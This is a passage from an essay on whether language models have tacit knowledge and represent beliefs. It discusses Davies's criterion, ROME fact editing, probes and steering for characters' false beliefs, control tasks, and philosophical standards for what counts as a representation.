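This dispute over the word "belief" matters less for tacit knowledge, because Evans and Wright denied that tacit knowledge is belief. The state that Evans required for the name "a" contributes whenever the speaker hears "a", and it doesn't have to be inactive on any of those occasions. A network could therefore lack beliefs in the sense of Ramsey and colleagues and still have tacit knowledge. But Ramsey and colleagues also claimed that such a network stores every proposition across the whole network, which threatens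 the attribution of both beliefs and tacit knowledge. They admitted that the network might contain a hidden code with a separate part for each proposition, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but in 1990 they saw no reason to expect it.

### Nearness in place of an identical pattern

Budding accepts that a system with tacit knowledge needs a common mechanism, but in her view the mechanism's inputs don't have to share an identical property. It is enough if the network maps inputs with similar meanings to nearby points in its vector space, because nearby inputs will tend to engage the same mechanism. She attributes this mapping to the embedding layer, which turns each word into a vector. Words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, so a network that learns from contexts gives them similar vectors.

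For a word like "coffee", this concession to Davies is larger than necessary. A transformer starts with the same vector for "coffee" in every sentence, except that some models add information about the word's position. Millière and Buckner describe these initial vectors as generic, and only the later layers adapt them to the context. So all inputs containing "coffee" do share an identical property. Budding needs the weaker condition for inputs that express the same thing in different words, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built in Paris".

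Inputs can share a property without being processed by a common mechanism, though. Network A received the same eight digits for "dogs" in every sentence about dogs, and Ramsey and colleagues still found no separate part of the network for any fact about dogs. Whether Davies's constraint holds depends on what the later layers do with the shared part of the input.

Nearness has the same weakness, and Network A again provides an example. The network correctly rejected "Cats have scales", which was not among its training sentences. In Ramsey and colleagues' coding, the nearest training sentence is "Cats have paws", which differs in only two of the 16 digits. That sentence is true, so a network that treated neighbours alike would have accepted "Cats have scales" as well. These codes were arbitrary, whereas the vectors in a language model reflect meaning far better.

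Still, similarity in meaning is often the wrong guide to belief. "Tom saw Mia move the keys" and "Tom never saw Mia move the keys" involve the same people and objects but should lead to opposite predictions about where Tom will look. A mechanism that handled both stories about moved keys and stories about out-of-date gossip would also have to ignore most of what makes stories similar.

It is also unclear whether the nearness of a model's vectors causes anything. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, counts an inner state as a representation only if it carries information and plays a role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink the printer used, but that information doesn't help anyone find their way. Likewise, a researcher could learn a lot about meaning from the distances between a model's vectors even if those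 distances don't affect how the model processes its inputs.

### Directions as shared properties

A direction in activation space is a better candidate for what Davies wanted. Each unit computes a weighted sum, so it responds to how far an activation vector extends in one direction and is unaffected by anything at right angles to it. For example, a mechanism that reads only the first number in a list of three will respond identically to (1, 0, 5) and (1, 9, 0), which are more than ten units apart, but differently to (0, 0, 5), which is only one unit from (1, 0, 5).

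The pattern for "coffee" could therefore change with its context while its component in one direction stayed the same. That component would be a property of the pattern, and it would determine how the next mechanism responded. This fills the gap between steps 3 and 4 of Davies's argument in a way that favours the network. Stories with no important word in common could also engage the same mechanism, if the earlier layers gave them the same component in some direction.

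Interpretability researchers have found candidates for such directions. Budding cites Templeton and colleagues (2024), who extracted interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In this research, a feature is usually a direction that becomes active for a recognisable topic or property. A feature's label describes only when the feature is active, not what it does.

Millière and Buckner describe a result that is closer to the structure Davies had in mind. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how language models track which attribute belongs to which entity, for example that the cup is green and the plate is red. They found that the models link entities to attributes by adding abstract "binding ID" vectors to the activations for both. Such a mechanism could link many different entities and attributes, much as Evans's axiom for combination joins any name to any predicate. In that respect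 it resembles a general principle more than a stored fact.

Some philosophers would see this as a victory for symbolic AI. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a network either fails to explain why people who understand "Jerry loves Paul" also understand "Paul loves Jerry", or explains it only by implementing a symbolic system. Millière and Buckner think it is unsettled which of these is true of transformers. The answer makes no difference for Davies's criterion, since a network that implements a symbolic system would still have shared properties and common mechanisms.

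### Tracing and editing a fact

Budding's evidence that language models have common mechanisms comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), a study by Kevin Meng and colleagues of how models recall facts. The study used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights and are very small by current standards.

They first looked for the activations that matter when a model completes a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". Their method, causal tracing, first corrupts the model's activations until it no longer predicts "Paris". The researchers then restore the original activations in one place at a time and check whether the correct prediction returns. They found that the feed-forward networks in the middle layers were important, especially at the last token of the subject, here "Tower".

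Meng and colleagues proposed that these feed-forward networks store facts as key-value pairs. The key is a vector that represents the subject, and the value is a vector that carries information about it, such as its location. They tested this by writing new facts into the models with a method called rank-one model editing (ROME).

ROME changes one matrix of weights, *W*, in the feed-forward network of one layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains the steps. The vector that reaches *W* at the last token of the subject serves as the key, *k*. The method then searches for a value, *v*, that makes the model give the new answer, say "Rome", when *v* replaces the matrix's normal output. Finally, it adds a matrix to *W* so that *k* now produces approximately *v*. The simplest way to do this is

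*W*′ = *W* + *d k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*), where *d* = *v* − *W k*.

The added matrix has rank one, because it is the product of a single column vector and a single row vector. For any other input *x*, the output of the new matrix is

*W*′*x* = *W x* + (*k* · *x* / *k* · *k*) *d*.

The input *k* receives the full change, *d*. A paraphrase whose input has a component in the direction of *k* that is 90% as large receives 90% of the change, and an input at right angles to *k* receives none. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes how ROME's actual formula also uses statistics about many other subjects, so that they are less likely to change. The edit's effect on an input still depends on the input's component in one direction, not on its overall nearness to *k*.

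Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 edits to GPT-J. They measured generalisation, which is whether the new fact appears when the prompt is reworded, and specificity, which is whether facts about other subjects stay the same. Every other method did badly on at least one measure. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J, for example, produced the new answer every time, but the model then got almost 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. ROME did well on both measures, though its scores were below 100%. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found the important activations.

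Budding takes this as preliminary evidence of causal common factors, because the edits spread to paraphrases as they would in her toy network with a shared mechanism. The results also challenge Ramsey and colleagues' view that their networks would need extensive retraining to learn one more proposition, since ROME adds one without retraining and leaves most of the others unchanged.

Although the network seems to look up items by key, its knowledge is not explicit in the way a database's is. A database keeps each sentence as a separate item, whereas here a single matrix holds all the key-value pairs added together. Budding also points out that "explicit" can have a more or less demanding sense. If researchers need special tools to find a rule in a network, the rule is tacit in the sense that nobody can simply read it off. It could still be explicit in the sense that someone could, in principle,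 say which rule the network encodes.

### What an edit reveals about the original

Peter Hase and colleagues challenged the link between causal tracing and editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* Budding reports that they repeated the experiments and found that editing other locations worked about as well as editing the locations identified by causal tracing. Tracing may show where a fact matters but not the best place to change it.

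The way ROME works helps explain this. It searches for whatever value will produce the desired answer, so it can succeed wherever information about the subject passes on its way to the output, even if the information isn't stored there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* notes that one can treat any linear transformation as a memory of keys and values, and it applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture from the transformer.

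So a successful edit is poor evidence that the network originally stored the fact at the edited location, but better evidence of a shared route for related sentences. If an edit made with one sentence changes the answers to its paraphrases, all of these sentences must produce similar vectors at that location, and the later layers must respond to the new value in similar ways. This is part of what Davies required. But the edit introduces a new cause, and the original answers might have had several different causes. To show that one mechanism caused them all, an experimenter has to disable it and see whether those answers all fail together.

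Later researchers have treated editing more as a practical tool than as a way of locating knowledge. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, applies ROME to a software library's default layer without causal tracing. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how the rank-one form of an edit can help identify the edited layer. If edits are this recognisable in the weights, it would be unwise to assume that the network stores facts learned in training in the same form.

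How far an edit spreads also matters. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, one of Meng and colleagues' models wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. This follows from the new fact together with other facts about Berlin, rather than paraphrasing the new fact. One example can't show how reliably edits have such effects, and neither can high scores on paraphrases.

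Suppose that, after the edit, the model still placed the tower beside the Seine. It would seem to have learned the tower's river separately from its city, and the edited mechanism would be a common cause of only some of its answers about where the tower is. This would show that the researcher had chosen too broad a pattern. It would not refute the claim that the model has tacit knowledge, because Davies defines causal systematicity relative to a pattern.

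A bigger gap separates these experiments from tacit knowledge of a theory. Each edited fact concerns a single subject, and in Budding's examples every sentence about the Eiffel Tower contains its name, but the stories that fall under a principle about belief may have no such word in common. Evidence that a network has a common mechanism for sentences about the Eiffel Tower is therefore only weak evidence that it has one for all stories in which someone misses a change.

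### Superposition and redundancy

Even if a network has a mechanism for each principle, the mechanisms may be hard to separate. A network can represent more features than it has units by using the same units for several features, which researchers call superposition. A space with a thousand dimensions has at most a thousand directions at right angles to one another. It can hold many more directions if they overlap slightly, but then changing one feature also changes the others a little. In the simple formula for an edit, an input with a 5% component in the direction of the key receives 5% of the change. This may be one reason why ROME's specificity is below 100%.

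A network with superposition cannot meet a version of Davies's criterion that requires a separate group of units for each principle. Superposition is less of a problem if a mechanism can consist of directions in activation space and the weights that respond to them. Two mechanisms can then share units and still have mostly different effects, but meeting the criterion becomes a matter of degree. If changing the mechanism for one principle always changes the answers under another, there is little reason to say that the network has two mechanisms.

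Redundancy causes the opposite difficulty, because several parts of a network may do similar work. Budding suggests that a common factor could span several layers, in which case tracing one layer at a time would find only part of it. This might also help explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in so many places.

Whether redundancy counts against tacit knowledge depends on how the network uses the copies. The speaker with ten copies of the information about John failed Davies's test because she used a different copy for each sentence. If she used all ten copies for every sentence, they would together form one mechanism behind all ten judgements, and she would pass. Damage might then have no visible effect until she had lost most of her copies.

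An experimenter who disables one layer of a language model and sees no effect can't conclude that the model has no common mechanism. She would have to disable several layers at once and check whether the answers that fall under the principle fail together while unrelated answers are unaffected.

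## What probes find in stories about false belief

Before an experimenter can disable a mechanism that handles beliefs, she needs some idea of where it is, and probes are one way to look for it. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on stories like Tom's, and several later studies of characters' beliefs build on their method.

### Two labels for every statement

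The stories come from BigToM, a dataset that Gandhi and colleagues made in 2023 by having GPT-4 fill in 200 templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in another.

Zhu and colleagues followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains. They then labelled the statement from two viewpoints, that of an all-knowing reader and that of Noor:

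| Noor and the swap | Statement | True for the reader | True for Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees it | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| She sees it | Oat milk | No | No |
| She misses it | Almond milk | Yes | No |
| She misses it | Oat milk | No | Yes |

The researchers ran Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, on all four combinations for each story and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head they fitted two logistic-regression probes, one for the reader's label and one for Noor's. They chose each probe's weights to minimise the average of

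−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true from that viewpoint, and *y* is 1 if the label is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". This penalises confident mistakes. If the label is "no", a probe that gives a probability of 0.99 pays about 4.6, while one that gives 0.5 pays about 0.7.

### How well the probes did

Probes on the best head decoded the reader's label with 97.8% accuracy on held-out examples, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, and many heads in the middle layers came close. The reader's label records only whether the statement is true in the story, though Zhu and colleagues interpret this result as showing the model's own belief. Probes can also detect the truth of sentences without a story. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes one by Bürger and colleagues (2024) that classified 94% of such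 sentences correctly.

Noor's label was harder to predict. Probes on most attention heads did no better than guessing, and the best averaged 78.3% accuracy. A second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, showed the same bias towards the reader's viewpoint.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the experiment on 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. They probed the vector that each layer passes to the next, rather than the separate heads. The probes decoded the reader's label with 95% accuracy even from a Pythia model with 70 million weights. Accuracy on the character's label depended much more on the model. It was about 60% for the 12-billion-weight Pythia and about 80% for the 13-billion-weight Llama-2, which was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

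Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions and hold conversations also raised accuracy on the character's label. At the best layer, the gain was 20 points in the smallest Llama-2, 11 in the middle one and 5 in the largest, with 70 billion weights. Bortoletto and colleagues fit a logarithmic curve to the base Llama-2 models and a straight line to the fine-tuned ones, but three sizes are too few to establish either trend.

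Accuracy on the character's label also generally fell when the researchers changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, such as putting ten random tokens before the statement or adding an irrelevant statement from another story. It fell even when they added "In the end", which they had expected to help by clarifying which moment the statement was about. Stating Noor's initial belief raised accuracy. Accuracy on the reader's label stayed at about 95% or higher throughout. A probe can fail because the same information has moved to another direction, so these drops don't show that the model no longer represents what Noor believes.

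*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* extends the method to models that take video as well as text. Its dataset, GridToM, has 1,296 short videos of two agents moving around three rooms, each with a written description. An agent who closes a door can't see what happens outside. In two models with about 7 billion weights each, probes on many attention heads from the middle layers onwards distinguished correct from incorrect examples. An example could count as incorrect because it had the wrong viewpoint or the wrong conclusion about the agent's belief, so a probe could do well partly by recognising whose view the input presents.

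### Two cues and their combination

A probe that detected only the phrase "does not see" would predict Noor's label no better than chance, because the statement is true for her in half of the stories in which she misses the swap and in half of those in which she sees it. These labels are therefore better designed than labels that only record whether a story involves a false belief, which a probe could predict perfectly from the phrase alone.

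Two cues together determine the label: whether the statement describes the pitcher's new state, and whether Noor saw the change. Suppose a model's activations encode each cue separately. Let *a* be 1 if the statement is about almond milk and −1 if it is about oat milk, and let *s* be 1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she doesn't. A linear probe computes *ua* + *vs* + *c*, with *u*, *v* and *c* fixed by training, and outputs "yes" if the result is positive.

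To get both "yes" cases right, the probe needs *u* + *v* + *c* > 0 and −*u* − *v* + *c* > 0. Adding these gives *c* > 0. To get both "no" cases right, it needs *u* − *v* + *c* < 0 and −*u* + *v* + *c* < 0, which together give *c* < 0. No probe can satisfy all four conditions, so a linear probe with only the two separate cues can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%.

Zhu and colleagues found that their ten best heads all beat a baseline of exactly 75%. This suggests that the heads contain some combination of the two cues, which the model must have computed in earlier layers. But the margins were small, between 1.5 and 3.3 points. The best probes on the fine-tuned Llama-2 models exceeded 80%, which is stronger evidence of a combination.

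A model may combine the right two cues without representing belief. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) discusses evidence that language models make many such combinations available to linear probes, including ones with no obvious use. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two things is true. Noor's label is the reverse, true when the cues match.) A useful comparison would be a probe for an equally complex but pointless combination, such as whether the statement's truth matches the story's being set indoors (both or neither). If that probe also reached 78%, the result for Noor's label would be weak evidence that the model represents belief.

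Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to identify which of the table's four rows an example came from. The probe on the best head was 79.0% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing, and they took this as evidence that single heads encode both viewpoints together. But each row corresponds to one pair of values for *a* and *s*, and a four-way linear probe can identify all four pairs from the two separate cues. It could therefore score 100% on a model that had never combined what Noor saw with what the statement says.

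### What control tasks can rule out

A probe is itself trained, so it may have learned some of what researchers credit to the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. They used parts of speech as their example. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe could label "walk" a verb by memorising the word, without using any information about its role in the sentence.

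Hewitt and Liang therefore train the same kind of probe on a control task. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabel the whole text accordingly. If "walk" becomes a preposition, it is a preposition everywhere. The model can't have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

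selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a large probe scores 94% on real parts of speech and 90% on randomly assigned ones. Its selectivity is 4 points, so memorisation could explain nearly all of its success. A linear probe that scores 92% and 62% on the same two tasks has a selectivity of 30 points. It is slightly less accurate but gives better evidence that the activations contain grammatical information.

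*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has only one label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that had looked highly selective by another measure, and found that it scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using a probe, which also takes into account how much effort the probe needs to learn them.

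For their own control, Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on belief labels shuffled at random among the examples. These probes scored about 50%, and the researchers concluded that the original probes were not exploiting spurious patterns. But that score was almost inevitable, because the shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to new examples. Even a probe that memorised every training example would score about 50% on new ones. In Hewitt and Liang's task, by contrast, a probe can memorise the label for "walk" and use it again when the word reappears.

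In their other, more informative control, they compressed the activations to between 2 and 1,000 numbers, keeping the directions in which the activations vary most. The probes generally kept most of their accuracy with far fewer numbers than the model uses, so they didn't depend on having thousands of adjustable weights. However, a prominent surface cue would also survive compression, so the probes could still have been relying on one.

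Results from the early layers are some indirect evidence against crude shortcuts. Probes there did worse than guessing on the character's label. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and note that Zhu and colleagues' code raised such scores to 50%. The design of the labels may also have contributed. Changing either the statement or what Noor sees reverses her label, so the examples most similar to a given one have the opposite label. If some versions of a story are in the training set and others in the test set, a probe that relies on overall similarity will usually be wrong. In that case, high scores in later layers can't come from overall similarity alone.

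A probe for belief can have high selectivity, meaning it does much better on real labels than on random ones, just by detecting a phrase that tends to accompany the belief. Random labels remove the link between the label and every cue at once, so they can't separate the phrase from the belief. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far for belief when it says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. A better control would vary one cue and hold the others fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a different problem, in which an activation's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicts its label. Its control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, so a probe can't beat the control by recognising positions.

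*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) goes further by testing its hypothesis against rivals. It uses "belief" in a statistical sense, to mean the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of a random process. The study measures how much better these probabilities can be decoded than would be expected if the model tracked only something simpler, such as its predictions of the next token. Across 40 processes, the observed advantage over the controls followed the advantage that theory predicted. In Noor's case, a natural rival hypothesis is that the activations contain only the two cues or a mechanical combination of them.

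BigToM's control stories, in which the event changes nothing relevant, could help test this. For example, a musician starts playing while Noor makes the drink. If she doesn't notice the musician, she still correctly believes that the pitcher contains oat milk. A probe that had learned "reverse the truth whenever the character does not notice something" would get this wrong. Bortoletto and colleagues used these stories to evaluate steering but not to evaluate their probes. Another useful test would be a story in which Noor misses the swap and the coworker then tells her about it.

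### The best of a thousand heads

Mistral-7B has 1,024 attention heads, so the best-scoring one will look good partly by luck. Suppose none of them carried information about Noor's label and a researcher tested a probe on each with 100 examples. Each probe would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores were independent, the best would typically reach about 66%.

Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by repeating the analysis on 100 random splits. Their main results describe a group of heads with over 80% accuracy on Noor's label, but no head averaged more than 78.3% over the 100 splits. They corrected their significance tests for the ten heads they examined, but not for the other thousand they considered when choosing those ten. Because the splits reuse the same stories, they are not independent, and the reported uncertainty of about one point either way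 is probably too small.

Luck is still a poor explanation for the whole result, because all ten of the best heads are in the tenth layer, and lucky heads would be scattered across the model. Selection matters more for the comparison with 75%, where the conclusion depends on a difference of a few points.

### Steering along the directions

Researchers can also shift activations along a probe's direction while the model answers questions. Zhu and colleagues did this to 16 heads at once by adding *ασθ* to each head's output, where *θ* is the direction, *σ* is how much the activations normally vary along it, and *α* sets the strength of the shift.

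Pushing along the direction for Noor's label had almost no effect. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions went from 33% to 30%, no better than with a push in a random direction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stronger signal for the reader's viewpoint may have masked it. It is also possible that the direction represents only "Noor would accept this statement", which doesn't favour either of the two answers.

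The direction for the last row of the table, where the statement is true for Noor and false for the reader, did work. It doubled Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. This pattern would be expected if the push made the model treat characters as mistaken. Because the four-way probe can work from separate cues, the direction might represent little more than "the character missed the change, and this statement is no longer true".

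The most useful measure is how often a model answers both versions of a story correctly, because a model that always assumes the character is mistaken gets every false-belief question right but never gets both versions right. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after steering. The text models answer questions about what the character believes after the event, and the video models answer GridToM's simplest belief questions.

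| Study | Model | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 95 → 85 | 33 → 66 | 31 → 58 |
| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-7B | 73 → 63 | 47 → 74 | 37 → 38 |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-chat | 84 → 97 | 56 → 94 | 47 → 91 |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | 90 → 99 | 87 → 97 | 78 → 95 |
| *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* | LLaVA-Next-Video | 53.2 → 63.8 | 42.8 → 51.6 | 0.8 → 22.0 |
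| *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* | Qwen2-VL | 26.6 → 60.4 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 23.6 → 31.2 |

Mistral improved on this measure, while DeepSeek mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Some of Mistral's gain had nothing to do with belief. Steering corrected 33 of its 100 false-belief answers, but in at least three of these the unsteered model had described the belief correctly and put the wrong letter beside it. For example, it had written that Juan believes his tomatoes are "ripe and perfect" next to the letter for the other option. LLaVA-Next-Video rose from 0.8% to 22.0%, which is still below the 25% that guessing would give.

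The directions transferred to other questions. When Zhu and colleagues took Mistral's direction from questions about belief and applied it to questions about what the character will do next, false-belief accuracy rose from 30% to 40%. Accuracy also rose from 63.8% to 71.0% on ToMi, a separate set of stories in a different style. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. These results could come from a mechanism behind several kinds of judgement about belief. They could also come from a shared signal that the character missed something, because almost all of the stories involve a character who may have missed a change.

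Bortoletto and colleagues obtained larger gains with a simpler method, contrastive activation addition. They ran the model on each story twice, once with the right answer attached and once with the wrong one, and averaged the difference between the activations:

*v* = average of [*h*(story + right answer) − *h*(story + wrong answer)].

Adding a multiple of *v* at one layer while Llama-2-13B-chat answered new questions raised the share of pairs it answered correctly from 47% to 91%. The same kind of vector raised the share from 31% to 87% on questions that give the character's action and ask for the belief behind it.

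Some of their results are less clear. Four of the models scored exactly 44% on true-belief questions, false-belief questions and pairs in all three kinds of task, as they would if they always chose the same letter and the right answer had the same letter in both versions of each story. Several models' rise from 44% to about 54% on pairs could then be little more than a switch to the other letter. Bortoletto and colleagues also report the best layer and strength separately for each score, so a model's three scores sometimes come from different settings. Llama-2-13B-chat's gain on the basic belief questions avoids both problems, because all three scores come from one setting and reach 91% or more.

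A more basic uncertainty is what *v* represents. By construction, it separates right answers from wrong ones. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret it as the direction for taking another person's perspective, but steering with it might make a model better at choosing correct answers in general. The stories about irrelevant events, which were meant to show that steering does no harm elsewhere, could have provided some evidence on this. However, their published scores, layers and strengths are identical to those for the true-belief stories for all 12 models, so they may be the same results printed twice.

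Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, asked what else changes inside a model when such a vector improves its answers. They steered Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 false-belief questions, and its accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. Each question had two options, so the steered model still did worse than guessing. Steering corrected 217 answers, but the net gain was 142, so it must also have spoiled 75 that had been right. They don't report scores on true-belief questions, so the model may simply have become more likely to say that characters are mistaken. BigToM has only 200 templates, and the questions they used to build the vector may well share stories with the test questions.

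To explain the gain, Chulo and Joshi trained 45 more probes for what they call cognitive actions, such as questioning an assumption or perceiving an emotion. They used 31,500 short first-person stories generated by Gemma as training examples. During steering, the probes for emotional content were active in more layers, and several probes for analytical thinking were active in fewer. Chulo and Joshi conclude that emotional understanding mediates the improvement.

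The evidence is only correlational. Showing mediation would require suppressing the emotional activity during steering and checking whether the gain disappeared. The probes were also trained on first-person stories about feelings, so they may respond to any talk of people's inner lives rather than to emotion specifically. The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the abstract gives an average increase of 2.23 layers for perceiving emotion and the results section gives 1.73.

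The steering results show that pushing activations in these regions along particular directions can change a model's answers about belief in ways that random pushes of the same kind do not. They don't show that the model relies on those directions when nobody interferes, because a strong push can put it into a state it would never otherwise reach, where its answers may change for reasons that don't apply to its normal processing. Circuit studies look for evidence of normal use by tracing how a model computes its answer.

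### Newer and larger models

The largest model in these studies is Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Newer models are much better at the behaviour that the probes are supposed to explain. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested models on tasks that required them to act strategically on what they and others know. Models released before mid-2025 failed all the tasks, while more recent ones matched people at modelling what others know. All the models in the probing studies above were released before mid-2025.

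Larger models may well contain clearer information about characters' beliefs, since probe accuracy rose with size in both model families that Bortoletto and colleagues tested. But better answers could also come from computations that a linear probe can't detect at the last token. Zhu and colleagues found that probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones on Mistral.

*CoSToM* (2026) replaces the small classifier with a second copy of the language model. One copy reads a dialogue, and the researchers insert its activations from a chosen layer into the other copy, which answers a question about what a speaker believes, wants or intends. This method can recover information in forms that a weighted sum would miss, and it doesn't require a separate probe for each kind of mental state. But the second copy can perform far more complex computations than a logistic regression, so if the activations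 contain only a summary of who saw what, it may infer the speaker's belief from that summary.

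## When a decodable variable counts as a representation of belief

If a probe still predicted what Noor believes after better controls had ruled out every surface cue, her belief would be decodable, but the model might still not represent it. Cognitive scientists appeal to representations to explain behaviour. They say that a system succeeds at a task because it represents a feature, and that it would do worse if it didn't. Many machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely and call any intermediate activation a representation, so in their sense a model represents everything a probe can find and much more.

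### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the stricter notion into conditions that experimenters can test. One of her examples is a model that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher might suggest that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation can only be true or false if there is a fact about how the model represents parts of speech. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

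- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

A successful probe is enough to establish information. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activations, the information they share is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

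where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty, so the loss sets a minimum on the information. For example, if Tom thinks the keys are in the bowl in half of the stories and in the drawer in the other half, *H*(*Z*) is one bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.4 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.6 bits about his belief.

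To test whether a model uses the information, an experimenter has to remove it and see whether the model does worse, as Lasri and colleagues did with grammatical number. This is hard because nobody knows how the later layers use the information, if they use it at all. Erasing what one probe detects might leave the same information in another form. Harding proposes considering every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, and requiring an intervention that makes every such probe's predictions less certain. She suggests that plausible stand-ins will usually be linear and no larger than necessary.

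The intervention also has to leave the model's other information intact. To choose "waves" over "wave" in "The man with the children waves at us", a model may use both the number of each noun and the structure of the sentence. If an attempt to erase information about number also damages information about structure, a drop in performance doesn't show which of them the model needed.

Harding includes misrepresentation because representations should explain failures as well as successes. Suppose Tom wrongly believes the keys are in the bowl, but a model predicts that he will look in the drawer. The activations may have encoded his belief incorrectly, or later layers may have failed to use a correct encoding. Correcting the activations would repair only the first kind of error. Tom's own mistake is not a misrepresentation by the model, because a variable that encodes "bowl" represents his false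 belief correctly.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), which examines whether models retract their own wrong answers, gives an example of a state that can be wrong and still guide behaviour. According to its probes, models tended to represent the answers they stood by as correct and the ones they retracted as incorrect, even when this was false. Steering this representation changed whether a model retracted its answer.

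Yetman accepts conditions close to Harding's information and use conditions but rejects her misrepresentation condition. A map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly will serve a driver who stays on the highways. A driver with a perfect map will get lost if she reads the compass backwards. Success depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether it is correct, so Yetman thinks correctness shouldn't be part of the test. But Harding requires only that error be possible, and the highway map meets that condition because it contains many errors. The example counts against making success a condition of representation, which is a stronger requirement than Harding's.

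Yetman's other disagreement with Harding matters more for the Tom example. Harding's conditions apply relative to a task, whereas Yetman wants a representation to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map helps its owner travel between any two points in the city. A variable might help a model predict where Tom will look for his keys, but not what he would tell a friend who asked about them. That variable would satisfy Harding's conditions for the first task, but it would be a poor candidate for a representation of what Tom believes.

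### Four standards for the model's own beliefs

Harding wrote about properties of language, such as parts of speech. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask a related question about any beliefs the model itself has. They look for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief don't work well on it. For example, economists can learn what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it.

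"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to varying degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

**Accuracy** requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer correctly, because true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's good performance. If the decoded beliefs were mostly false and the model performed just as well, they would not explain its performance. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly argued that to interpret a stranger's language, one has to start by assuming that the stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but decided that reasonableness would be much harder to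 test.

Researchers test a probe on statements with known answers. They therefore can't use "humans have free will" or "string theory is correct", even though people would most like to know what a model believes about questions like these.

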